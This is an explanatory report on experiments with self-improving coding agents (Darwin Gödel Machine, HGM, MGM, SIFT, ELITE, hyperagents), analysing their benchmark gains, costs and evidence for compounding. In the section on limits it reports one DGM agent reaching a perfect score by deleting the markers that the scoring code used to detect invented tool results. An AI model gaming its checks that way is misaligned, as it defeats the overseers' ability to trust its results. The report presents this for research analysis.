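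The largest training gains were at other companies. Klarna, a payments firm, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, as much as 69 successive 1% gains would achieve. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, got a roughly fourfold speed-up in training and running models of the forces between atoms. Their original code may have had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which Google's specialists had already worked on heavily. These gains don't feed back into AlphaEvolve, because it doesn't use either company's model to write its edits. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026. According to Beyer (2026), a product manager there, the customer still provides the starting algorithm and the goals.

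Other groups have reproduced the search method. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This is good evidence that the method works outside Google. However, the benchmarks measure algorithm discovery rather than gains in model training, and outside teams cannot rerun Gemini's training to check the reported 1% cut in its training time.

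Later work on kernels has produced bigger speed-ups, but against a different baseline. *MaxKernel* (2026) reports that its agents' TPU code ran 1.62 times as fast, on average across a benchmark, as code a compiler produced automatically, whereas AlphaEvolve's improvement was over a rule written by experts. Even if a kernel that takes 5% of training time ran 1.62 times as fast, the whole run would get only about 2% shorter.

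People also continued to steer much of this work. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes 16 sessions between June and August 2026 in which agents optimising attention kernels for Nvidia chips made 11,532 tool calls and received 162 human messages, about one for every 71 calls. The messages included goals, questions and corrections.

By November 2026, Google DeepMind was using agents for more than isolated pieces of code. They controlled part of the lab's computing budget and chose and ran experiments for the next Gemini, Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. The lab has not disclosed how large that part is. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*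 (2026). He also said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

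## The Darwin Gödel Machine, May 2025

SICA let only its best version so far write the next edit, so it rarely built on an edit that lowered the score at first. The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, appeared a month later and keeps every version that still works. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Japanese company Sakana AI built it and describe it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and Darwin's theory of natural selection. The team also ran controls that separate the effect of self-editing from that of ordinary search.

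### How the search works

The archive starts with a single agent, which runs on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools. One runs commands. The other views and edits only whole files, so the agent has to write out an entire file to change one line. The team kept this agent simple so that improvements would be easy to see.

In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance depends on its score α, the share of test tasks it solved, and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code:

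weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. After nine working children, the stronger agent's weight drops to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The search therefore mostly picks strong agents but keeps trying weaker ones with few children.

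To find an improvement, the system then sends the record of one of the parent's failed tasks to o1, a separate OpenAI reasoning model, along with the parent's code, its attempted repair and the hidden tests. o1 proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request. The parent implements the request in a copy of its own code, which becomes its child. The team used o1 for the diagnosis because it reasoned better than the other models available, but saw no fundamental reason why the agent could not do this itself.

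Showing o1 the hidden tests created a risk that answers would leak into the agents' code. The team instructed o1 to avoid changes specific to any one project, and found no memorised answers when reading the logs and edits.

Each child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts another 50. A child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets 140 more, bringing its total to 200. This saves money by running fewer tests on weak agents. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored below its parent. In the main run, 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) qualified.

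An agent can rewrite its tools, its prompts and the steps it follows, but not the archive, the formula for choosing parents or the tests. The team acknowledged that these fixed rules might hold back any acceleration, and left editing them for future work. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, adds that the diagnosis step was also fixed and was a bottleneck.

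### Scores and costs

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Most of the money probably went to testing. A 60-task test cost about $350, so testing each of the 41 working child agents once would have cost about $14,000.

The 50% score comes from the 200 tasks used in the search, out of the benchmark's 500, and has a 95% confidence interval of about seven points either way. The 200 tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and 153 are from the web framework Django. They do not seem to have been unusually easy, though. OpenHands, a human-designed agent, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model, and 53.0% of the full set. The DGM had therefore roughly caught up with OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced.

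The team ran a second search on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages. Most of its tasks need a solution in only one file, whereas a SWE-bench repair may need changes to several. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits to the agent's code, and the cheaper o3-mini attempted the exercises. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used for the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

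Almost a third of the Polyglot gain disappeared on the wider test. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 exercises were probably no easier than the wider set. The search had picked an agent that was partly lucky on those exercises or partly adapted to them. The team did not run a similar check on all 500 SWE-bench tasks. Luck should matter less for the SWE-bench score because it was based on four times as many tasks as the 50 Polyglot exercises, but the 50% score may still be somewhat too high.

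### What the agents changed

Six edits separate the starting agent from the best one on SWE-bench. The first makes the agent reject any repair that is empty or changes only test files, and try again. Two more let it view a chosen range of lines and replace one exact piece of text without rewriting the rest of the file. Another makes it summarise the session when the record grows too long for the model.

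The last two edits change how the agent uses its attempts. It now writes up to three repairs, runs the project's existing tests on each and keeps the one that does best. Before each new attempt, it shows the model the earlier repairs and their test results. If several repairs tie, a model chooses between them. The best Polyglot agent arrived at a similar method, with up to three attempts and a detailed report on the failures of each.

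Text replacement was the most important of the six. Agent 24, the ancestor of many later agents, introduced it and solved 40.5% of the tasks. Agent 6 was an earlier attempt at smaller edits, but it kept the old command and added complicated options for changing lines or fragments of text. It solved only 23.3%. Smaller edits therefore helped little without a good implementation, and the archive allowed the search to try the idea again.

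The successful version resembled a tool in a simple agent that Anthropic had already built for the same model. Anthropic had found text replacement the most reliable of several ways to edit a file. Both designs make the edit only if the old text occurs exactly once, and both name the parameters old_str and new_str. Anthropic reported a score of 49% with its agent. The models behind the DGM may have been recalling a known design, as GPT-4 probably did in STOP.

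The later edits also made the agent more expensive to run. Writing three repairs takes roughly three times as much computation as writing one, so part of the rise in the score came from using more computation on each task. The team confirms that its better agents generally cost more to run than the first one, although some expensive agents did worse than cheap ones.

### The shape of the curve

The score rose 20.5 points by agent 24 but only 9.5 points over the next 56 agents, so progress per agent was about five times slower in the later part of the run. If the team spent evenly over the run, each point cost about $320 at first and about $1,600 later. The later gain is also hard to distinguish from noise, because two independent scores at these levels, on 200 tasks each, would have to differ by 9.7 points to be significant at the 95% level.

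The best agent's lineage contains only three edits after agent 24. In most of the remaining iterations, the search tried other branches or produced children that did not lead to the best agent.

The same line includes two dips, at iterations 4 and 56, where an agent scored below its parent but later had a descendant that beat every earlier agent. The team presents the dips as evidence for keeping weaker agents, since a useful change may not raise the score until others are added. One or both dips may be noise. A score near 20% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about five points, so a good agent can easily score below its parent. The archive would still be useful in that case, because it keeps good agents that scored low by chance.

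The second dip also shows that the search was still working, since the agent that overtook all the others came after iteration 56, in the last third of the run. Gains had slowed sharply, but the run was too short to establish a plateau. Sakana AI's announcement for general readers, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, reported that DGMs improve more as they receive more compute. The run supports this up to 80 iterations, with diminishing gains per iteration. The research paper leaves open whether a longer run would keep improving.

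Measurement error may have caused some of the slowdown. A score near 45% on 60 tasks has a standard error of more than six points, so the search would usually miss an edit that raised the score by two or three points. Early on, a better editing tool raised scores by much more than that, so it stood out. *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in its own long searches with a fixed evaluation, which stalled once all the strong candidates looked about equally good. More test tasks would help if this was the DGM's main difficulty, but better measurement would change little if the agents had run out of good ideas.

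### The control runs

To check whether the agents' growing skill contributed to the gains, the team repeated the search with the original agent making every edit. The archive still grew, and improvements could still accumulate from parent to child, but the editor never improved. This is essentially the ADAS method, which uses a fixed designer.

In a second control, agents still edited themselves but had no archive, so each new working agent replaced the last. The team also tried a greedy version, which kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, much as SICA does.

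| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor, with archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Self-editing, always from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-editing, without archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With a fixed editor, scores rose quickly at first, and then the gains tapered off. The fixed editor still achieved 19 of the DGM's 30-point gain on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24-point gain on Polyglot, so about 60% of the gain did not require improving the editor. The evidence that self-editing helped is the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

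Without the archive, scores barely rose on SWE-bench and did not rise on Polyglot. If one edit damages an agent but leaves it able to change code, the damaged agent has to write the next edit, and the search cannot go back to a better one. A self-improving system can therefore compound its mistakes as well as its gains. The greedy version avoided this problem but did no better than the fixed editor. Neither self-editing nor broad exploration alone got past 40%.

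Some direct evidence also suggests that the agents became better editors. In the full DGM, 51.3% of children (41) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (26) when the original agent made every edit. An agent that can replace a few lines is less likely to break a file than one that has to rewrite all of it, and the same tool helps with both Django's files and the agent's own.

However, the DGM cost more than twice as much on SWE-bench as either of the two main controls, which cost about $10,000 each. At the same rate, the fixed editor could have run for about 176 iterations on the DGM's budget. The team argued that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stagnates. Nobody ran the extra iterations, which might not have closed the gap because the fixed editor's improvement had already tapered off.

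### How strong is the evidence for compounding?

The SWE-bench comparison rests on one run of each version. If both scores come from 200 tasks, luck in the testing alone would produce a gap of 11 points or more about 3% of the time. The search also involves luck, because a run that finds a good text-replacement tool early will do much better than one that finds only agent 6's clumsy one. One run of each version is too few to tell how often either happens.

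The team ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, and it reached a similar score each time, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These figures fit individual results of 38%, 42% and 42% on 50 exercises. The team reported no repeats of the controls. If the fixed editor's scores vary as much between runs as the DGM's, a gap this large between its single score of 28% and the DGM's mean would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Results on two benchmarks favor self-editing, so it likely has a real benefit, though the size is uncertain.

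That benefit is weaker than the compounding needed for a hard takeoff. The DGM pulled ahead of a search with a fixed editor, as it should if better agents make better edits. But accelerating gains would also have made the DGM's own curve steeper, and it became much flatter. This loosely resembles a p between 0 and 1 in the simple growth equation, though the run produced only a few real advances.

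A swap test between the first and last agents would be more direct. Zhang and colleagues later ran a similar test outside programming. They took agents from DGM runs that people had adapted to reviewing research papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, then used them as fixed editors to improve agents at a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 iterations, both these agents and the original agent produced almost no improvement. Whatever the DGM had learned about improving agents did not carry over to the new subject. The result does not rule out a gain in editing skill within programming, where the two control comparisons found one.

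### Transfer to other models and tasks

The team also moved the evolved scaffolds to models and benchmarks that had played no part in their evolution.

| Where the agent evolved | New test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | same benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | same benchmark, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
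| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | same benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot, which is good evidence that its tools were useful beyond particular Django bugs. The gain was four times as large with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with o3-mini, so a scaffold's value depends on the model that uses it.

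With the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The crude editing tool and the single attempt seem to have limited both models. With the evolved scaffold, switching to the newer model raised the score from 50.0% to 59.5%. This required no further search and added as many points as the last 56 agents had.

The Polyglot agent transferred poorly, gaining only about one point with the two Claude models, which is too little to count as an improvement. The team read these results as a sign that the changes generalise across models, but the changes more likely compensated mostly for weaknesses of o3-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 32.0% with the starting scaffold, more than o3-mini scored with the evolved one.

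Transfer between programming languages worked better. In a separate run, the team searched using only Python exercises, and the resulting agent scored about as well on the other languages as an agent that had evolved on all of them.

### The limits the team acknowledged

The DGM still fell short of the best closed commercial agents of its time, which teams of experts had built by hand, and later self-editing systems have beaten it. The DGM team said the search was expensive because the models reasoned less well than those experts, so the system had to try many changes to find a good one. The team expected further progress to need better reasoning and more efficient use of computing power.

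The design also assumes, as SICA's does, that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks will be better at improving itself. But fixing a known bug is different from working out what to improve in an agent. Wang and colleagues later found that an agent's benchmark score does not reliably match its potential for further self-improvement. The assumption is even weaker outside programming. Zhang and colleagues report that the original DGM had a median accuracy of 0% in five runs on predicting which papers a conference would accept. It reached 59% after people rewrote its diagnosis instructions for the task.

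An agent can also score well without solving the intended problem. In a side experiment meant to stop agents from inventing tool results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect the inventions.

The most basic limit is that the agents' edits cannot improve the frozen model. The team suggested that a future DGM could also rewrite its training script and update the model. They did not try this because training a model takes far more computing power than editing a scaffold and would have made the experiment much more complicated.

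## Successor systems, October 2025 to November 2026

Most systems that followed the DGM kept its basic loop and its frozen model. All of them produced agents that scored higher than their starting agents. Several also searched more efficiently, but people designed those improvements. Only one experiment gives good evidence that agents became better at improving agents, and in programming the system it tested gained no faster per round than the DGM.

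### Good agents do not reliably have good descendants

SICA and the DGM both prefer to build on agents with high benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) in October 2025, checked how well this works. HGM is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, whose work on clades (an ancestor and all its descendants) inspired it. The researchers ran all three methods and compared each method's rating of an agent with the best score any of its descendants reached.

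| Method | What it judges an agent by | Correlation with best descendant, SWE-bench Verified | Correlation with best descendant, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | its own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM | its own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM | results of its whole clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in how good its best descendant became.

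Inheritance probably explains some of that weak link. A child starts as a copy of its parent's code, so good agents would tend to have good descendants even if they were no better at editing. But many of these scores come from a few dozen tasks or fewer, and random error makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

HGM's advantage as a predictor is also less certain than the table suggests. The table gives more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, HGM's correlation on SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. Each method's figure also comes from a different family tree. Wang and colleagues did guard against circularity by leaving out an agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant when they tested HGM's prediction.

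The mismatch weakens the simplest argument for compounding, which assumes that an agent that programs better will also edit itself better. If the link is loose, a large gain in task skill may bring only a small gain in skill at self-improvement. For example, if each doubling of task ability makes an agent only 20% faster at improving itself, p in the growth equation is about 0.26, and each doubling takes about 1.7 times as long as the last. A search that selects only for task scores could also discard the agents that are best at self-improvement.

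Compounding is still possible under a loose link, but researchers have to measure it directly.

### How HGM searches

HGM scores an agent by the pooled results of its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 6 of its 10 tasks, but its descendants solved only 10 of 40. Agent B solved 4 of 10, and its descendants solved 24 of 40. SICA would select A, and the DGM usually would too. HGM ranks B higher because B's clade solved 28 of 50 tasks (56%), while A's solved 16 of 50 (32%).

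To choose which agent will write the next edit, HGM draws a random number for each one from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f))

Here s and f are the numbers of tasks that the agent's clade has solved and failed. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. Draws fall near the clade's success rate and vary less when it has more results. At first, an agent with no results is equally likely to draw any number between 0 and 1, so it has a fair chance of being tried. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1, reaches 2 halfway through and keeps rising, so the search favours the leading clades more strongly near the end.

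HGM also separates editing from testing. The DGM tests each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created, and finishes the batch even if the agent fails the early tasks. HGM assigns tests one at a time, mostly to agents that are doing well, and creates a new agent only when the number of agents is no greater than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this rule allows about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each.

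Wang and colleagues also proved that if a search knew exactly how good the best final agent in each clade would be, it could keep or reject the same edits as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that every edit uses the same amount of resources while proofs use none. HGM has only a rough estimate of how good those final agents would be, so the proof does not guarantee that its edits help.

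### HGM's results

In the main comparison, each method could use up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini attempted 60 tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen3-Coder model wrote the edits and a smaller one attempted the exercises.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Processor time | Polyglot | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | none | 20.3% | none |
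| SICA | 50.0% | stopped early | 25.4% | 572 hours |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 hours | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 hours | 30.5% | 347 hours |

HGM's lead over the DGM is within sampling error on both SWE-bench Verified, where it is two tasks out of 60, and Polyglot. The difference in processor time is much larger. The DGM used 2.4 times as much as HGM on one benchmark and 6.9 times as much on the other. Part of that saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which keeps the allocated processors busy, rather than from choosing better parents.

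*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that shares several members with Wang's, reports a similar result. The team ran the DGM and HGM three times each on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. HGM averaged 88.3% and the DGM 86.7%, a difference of one task. HGM took 15.7 hours and about $30, while the DGM took 43.2 hours and about $45. HGM is therefore faster and cheaper, but there is little evidence that it produces better agents.

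Wang and colleagues also ran HGM on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 tests. An agent using GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than any human-designed agent using the same model on the public ranking. This run used ten times as many tests as the smaller one and produced half the gain in points, though it started from a stronger agent. Much of the gain carried over to 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that were not in the search, where the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. All the experiments in the paper, including those with the other two methods, cost about $5,000 in total.

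None of this establishes that HGM's agents became better at improving agents. If an early agent invents a good editing tool, all its descendants inherit it and score well, so the clade's pooled results would be high even if every later edit were useless. One of HGM's agents did rewrite itself to make several successive edits whenever it was told to improve, which is at least a change to the improvement process. Wang and colleagues describe this as an interesting find but do not measure its effect.

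### Giving the editor more evidence

In the DGM and HGM, each edit responds to the record of one failed task. The failure may come from a general weakness in the agent or from an oddity of the task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's search but gives the model more to compare before it writes an edit.

The MGM system sometimes shows the model two of an agent's attempts at different tasks, so that the model can look for a fault common to both. At other times it shows attempts at the same task by agents from different branches of the family tree. If one agent solved a task that the other failed, the difference may show what the failing agent lacks. The failing agent then writes its own version of the missing step instead of copying the other agent's code. MGM also runs more tests on tasks that some agent has already failed, so that it can make these comparisons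 more often.

Liu and colleagues ran MGM and HGM with the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for 200 tests and 24 edits.

| Benchmark | Start | HGM | MGM | Time for MGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 96 hours |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% | 40 hours |

Both methods took about the same time on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. MGM's lead on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks. Its lead on Polyglot is about nine tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance variation in testing. The evolved agent scored 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot exercises, which is too close to 100% to tell from this run whether gains would have continued.

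When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between one agent's attempts at different tasks, the Polyglot result fell to 79.7%. Removing only the comparison between branches lowered it to 74.6%, below the 77.9% of HGM, which makes neither comparison. Either the remaining comparison did harm or results vary a good deal from run to run. Each version was run only once, so the benefit of each comparison is hard to judge.

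The changes evolved on Polyglot also helped on a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, raising the score from 16.7% to 26.7%. HGM's agent scored 13.3% on those tasks. With the stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same scaffold scored 96.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

MGM gained 42 points on Polyglot in 24 edits, while the DGM gained 24 in 80 iterations. Most of this difference cannot be credited to the method, because MGM used a much newer model and HGM gained 27 points with the same model. People also wrote the comparison methods, which stay fixed during the search. MGM's agents make better edits because they receive better evidence, but the experiment does not test whether later agents use that evidence better than earlier ones.

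### Spending less on tests

Testing is the main cost of these loops. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) measured the costs for one setup in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*. Writing an edit cost 12 cents, while testing the resulting agent on 50 Polyglot exercises cost $6. Their system, SIFT, uses a language model to compare the code of two agents and pick the one that looks better. Each comparison cost about 4 cents, so comparing a new agent with ten others cost about 40 cents, less than a tenth of the cost of testing it.

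SIFT combines these verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of pairwise contests into a ranking. Each agent i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that it beats agent j is

θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ)

So an agent with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts so far, then uses the resulting ranking and any test scores to choose parents. It can build on a promising agent before the tests finish.

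An early version appeared at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. According to *Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, it raised GPT-5 mini's success rate on part of SWE-bench Verified by more than 11% in fewer than three rounds, for $25 and within 15 hours of processor time. The first gains are therefore cheap, but the run was too short to show what happens afterwards.

The full version ran for 30 rounds on Polyglot, with a small Qwen3 model attempting the exercises. It cost $34 and used 224 hours of processor time. The best score on the 50 search exercises rose from 16% to 38%, but the rise on the full benchmark was about half as large, from 20.0% to 31.1%. HGM had reached 30.5% with the same model in 347 hours. The average score of all the agents rose steadily over the run. In another search that Fu and colleagues illustrate, the best agent was number 25 out of 30,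 so that search had not clearly stopped finding improvements either.

With o3-mini, SIFT went from 14.2% to 35.1% on the full benchmark, and three repeats ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. Fu and colleagues give the cost as $150 in one place and $87 in another. The DGM had reached 30.7% with o3-mini after 80 iterations. However, GPT-5.4, which judged SIFT's agents, was far stronger than the model that attempted the exercises. Without a judge, the search reached 29.8%. Some of SIFT's advantage therefore comes from the knowledge of a stronger model outside the loop.

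A second test, on a benchmark of long command-line tasks called TerminalBench, showed that a search score can be a poor guide to performance on the full benchmark. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 search tasks, and after 30 rounds the top-scoring agent solved 19, a gain of ten percentage points. Fu and colleagues then ran both agents three times on all 89 tasks, and the gain disappeared. The starting agent averaged 29.2% and the top-scoring agent 28.1%. The agent that the judge ranked first had solved only 18 tasks in the search, but averaged 36.7% on the full set.

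The judge had found two real faults in the top scorer's code that the test score did not reveal. The main new feature, a step for checking answers, was switched off by default. The new command tool was described as remembering earlier commands, but it started afresh with each one.

### Improving without any tests

Ren and colleagues removed benchmark tests from the loop altogether. In each round of their system, ELITE, the agent's model reads the agent's code, proposes seven improvements, and writes each into a separate copy of the agent. The model then inspects the seven versions, selects changes it judges compatible, and writes them into a single new agent. Automatic checks test whether the new agent starts, uses its tools correctly and keeps to the permitted files. If it fails, the old agent stays for the next round.

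One run with Claude Opus 5.5 produced six accepted offspring in ten rounds. The researchers measured scores only after the run, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

| Agent | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 71.7% | 43 |
| Accepted offspring 1 | 73.3% | 44 |
| Accepted offspring 3 | 80.0% | 48 |
| Accepted offspring 6 | 83.3% | 50 |

The first three accepted offspring added five solved tasks and the next three added two. That difference of three tasks is well within the noise, so it does not show that gains were slowing. The final agent also gained eight points on a sample of SWE-bench Verified and six on a sample of Polyglot, which makes it more likely that the agent's overall improvement was real.

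The slowdown is much clearer with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, the first accepted offspring, in round 2, raised the score from an initial 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more raised it to only 86.7%, and the score fell twice along the way. Over three runs, ELITE averaged 85.6%, close to the DGM and HGM. It took 4.9 hours and cost about $8.

The seven separate versions from the first successful round help explain the jump. One was badly broken and scored 3.3%. The other six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, although each contained a different improvement. Almost any sensible edit therefore produced most of the whole run's gain, which suggests that the starting agent had weaknesses that were easy to fix.

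ELITE's agents also did better on tasks outside the search. The DGM and HGM gained 27 and 28 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks used in their searches, but their agents stayed within about one and a half points of the starting agent on samples of SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. ELITE's agents gained nine points on Verified and five on Polyglot. A variant that tested the seven versions and kept the best one scored higher on SWE-bench Pro, at 91.7%, but lower than ELITE on the other two benchmarks. Repeated testing on a fixed set of tasks seems to have produced agents adapted to those tasks.

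Improvement still depended on automatic tests of whether the code worked. Without them, the average score over three runs was 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's.

Removing benchmark tests shortens the generation time to about half an hour. This raises c in the growth equation but not p, and ELITE's gains still came mostly at the start.

### Agents that rewrite the improvement procedure

The DGM's agents could not change the step that diagnosed their failures and proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues made this step editable. Each of their "hyperagents" is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The first meta agent had a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

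On Polyglot, the hyperagents did not improve faster per iteration than the DGM. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM's models and its 80 iterations. Over five runs, the hyperagents' median score on the search exercises rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, or 0.25 points per iteration. The DGM had gone from 14.0% to 38.0%, or 0.30 points per iteration. On the full benchmark, the hyperagents gained 18 points, while the DGM gained 16.5 from a higher start. The ability to rewrite the diagnosis step made no clear difference, perhaps because the DGM's human-written version was already good.

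Outside programming, letting agents edit their own improvement procedure helped more. In 100 iterations, the hyperagents' median accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0% to 71%. When the meta agent was kept fixed, the median stayed at 0%. The DGM reached 59% with instructions rewritten by people, which was not significantly worse than the hyperagents' result. Agents that edited their own improvement procedure could therefore replace this manual rewriting.

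The strongest evidence comes from the swap test on mathematics grading, in which the DGM's agents had achieved almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues also ran it with meta agents from the hyperagents' runs on paper review and robot training. The task agent started at 0%. Over 50 iterations, the median gain was zero with the original meta agent and 63 points with the evolved ones. Moving only the evolved meta agent to the new subject gave 62 points, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 10. The meta agents had become better at making improvements, and this ability carried over to another subject.

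However, the task agent started at 0% because its answers were in the wrong format, while random guessing among the four possible grades would score about 25%. Much of the gain therefore came from correcting the format, which the original meta agent had failed to do. The evolved meta agents had added a record of past scores and a written memory of what had worked. One memory entry described an edit that had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and the next edit corrected this.

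To test whether the advantage would keep growing, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents continue to edit themselves for 200 iterations on the grading task. Those that started with the evolved version reached 64%, and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference well within the noise. The first group improved faster at first, but the second caught up. Strong compounding should have widened the gap, although both groups may have been approaching a limit, since a human-designed grader scored 67%.

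In another experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They started with random choice, and in every run they soon reinvented a textbook method that balances promising candidates against neglected ones. Their average score on paper review and robot training was 49.1%, compared with 42.8% for random choice and 53.2% for the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

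All these comparisons count iterations, but an evolved agent may make more model calls in each one, so it could improve faster per iteration and still use more computation. Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

### The runs compared

The runs below used different models, benchmarks and starting agents, so the sizes of their gains are little help in judging which method is best. Comparing early and late gains within each run is more informative. In all four runs with a mid-run score in the table, more of the gain came early, though the SICA and Claude Opus 5.5 runs are too noisy for the split to be reliable. For SICA, the table uses the best score so far. The table gives the split's position where it is not the halfway point, and a dash means no split is given.

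| System | Model attempting the tasks | Rounds | Score on search tasks | Gain in points | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini | 15 | 17% to 53% | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| DGM, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | 20.0% to 50.0% | 30 | 20.5 (first 24 rounds) | 9.5 (last 56) |
| HGM, 60 tasks | GPT-5 mini | 800 tests | 40.0% to 56.7% | 16.7 | – | – |
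| HGM, 500 tasks | GPT-5 mini | 8,000 tests | 53.2% to 61.4% | 8.2 | – | – |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | o3-mini | 80 | 14.0% to 34.0% | 20 | – | – |
| MGM, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 68.3% to 78.3% | 10 | – | – |
| MGM, Polyglot | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 50.8% to 93.2% | 42.4 | – | – |
| SIFT, Polyglot | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 | 16% to 38% | 22 | – | – |
| ELITE, SWE-bench Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 (5 accepted) | 60.0% to 86.7% | 26.7 | 21.7 (first 2 rounds) | 5.0 (last 8) |
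| ELITE, SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 (6 accepted) | 71.7% to 83.3% | 11.7 | 8.3 (first 3 accepted) | 3.3 (last 3 accepted) |

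## How much of the gain belongs to the scaffold and how much to the model

At least four things could make gains shrink as a search goes on, as SICA's did. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one part of the experiment at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen model has reached its limit | Put a stronger model in the loop | Gains resume |
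| The benchmark is running out of solvable tasks | Use a harder benchmark | Gains resume with the same model |
| Early gains were partly luck | Retest the winner on new tasks | Much of the gain disappears |
| The search stopped too early | Run it longer | The score keeps rising |

More than one cause can contribute to the gain in the same run. Teams have tried versions of all four tests, but mostly on different systems.

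### Luck and shortcuts

Suppose a search produces 15 equally good agents, each with a true success rate of 50%, and scores each one on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 15 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring agent will score about 62%, 12 points above its true rate. On new tasks it would score about 50%.

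Luck alone also produces a flattening curve. The table shows the expected best score so far in a search where no agent improves.

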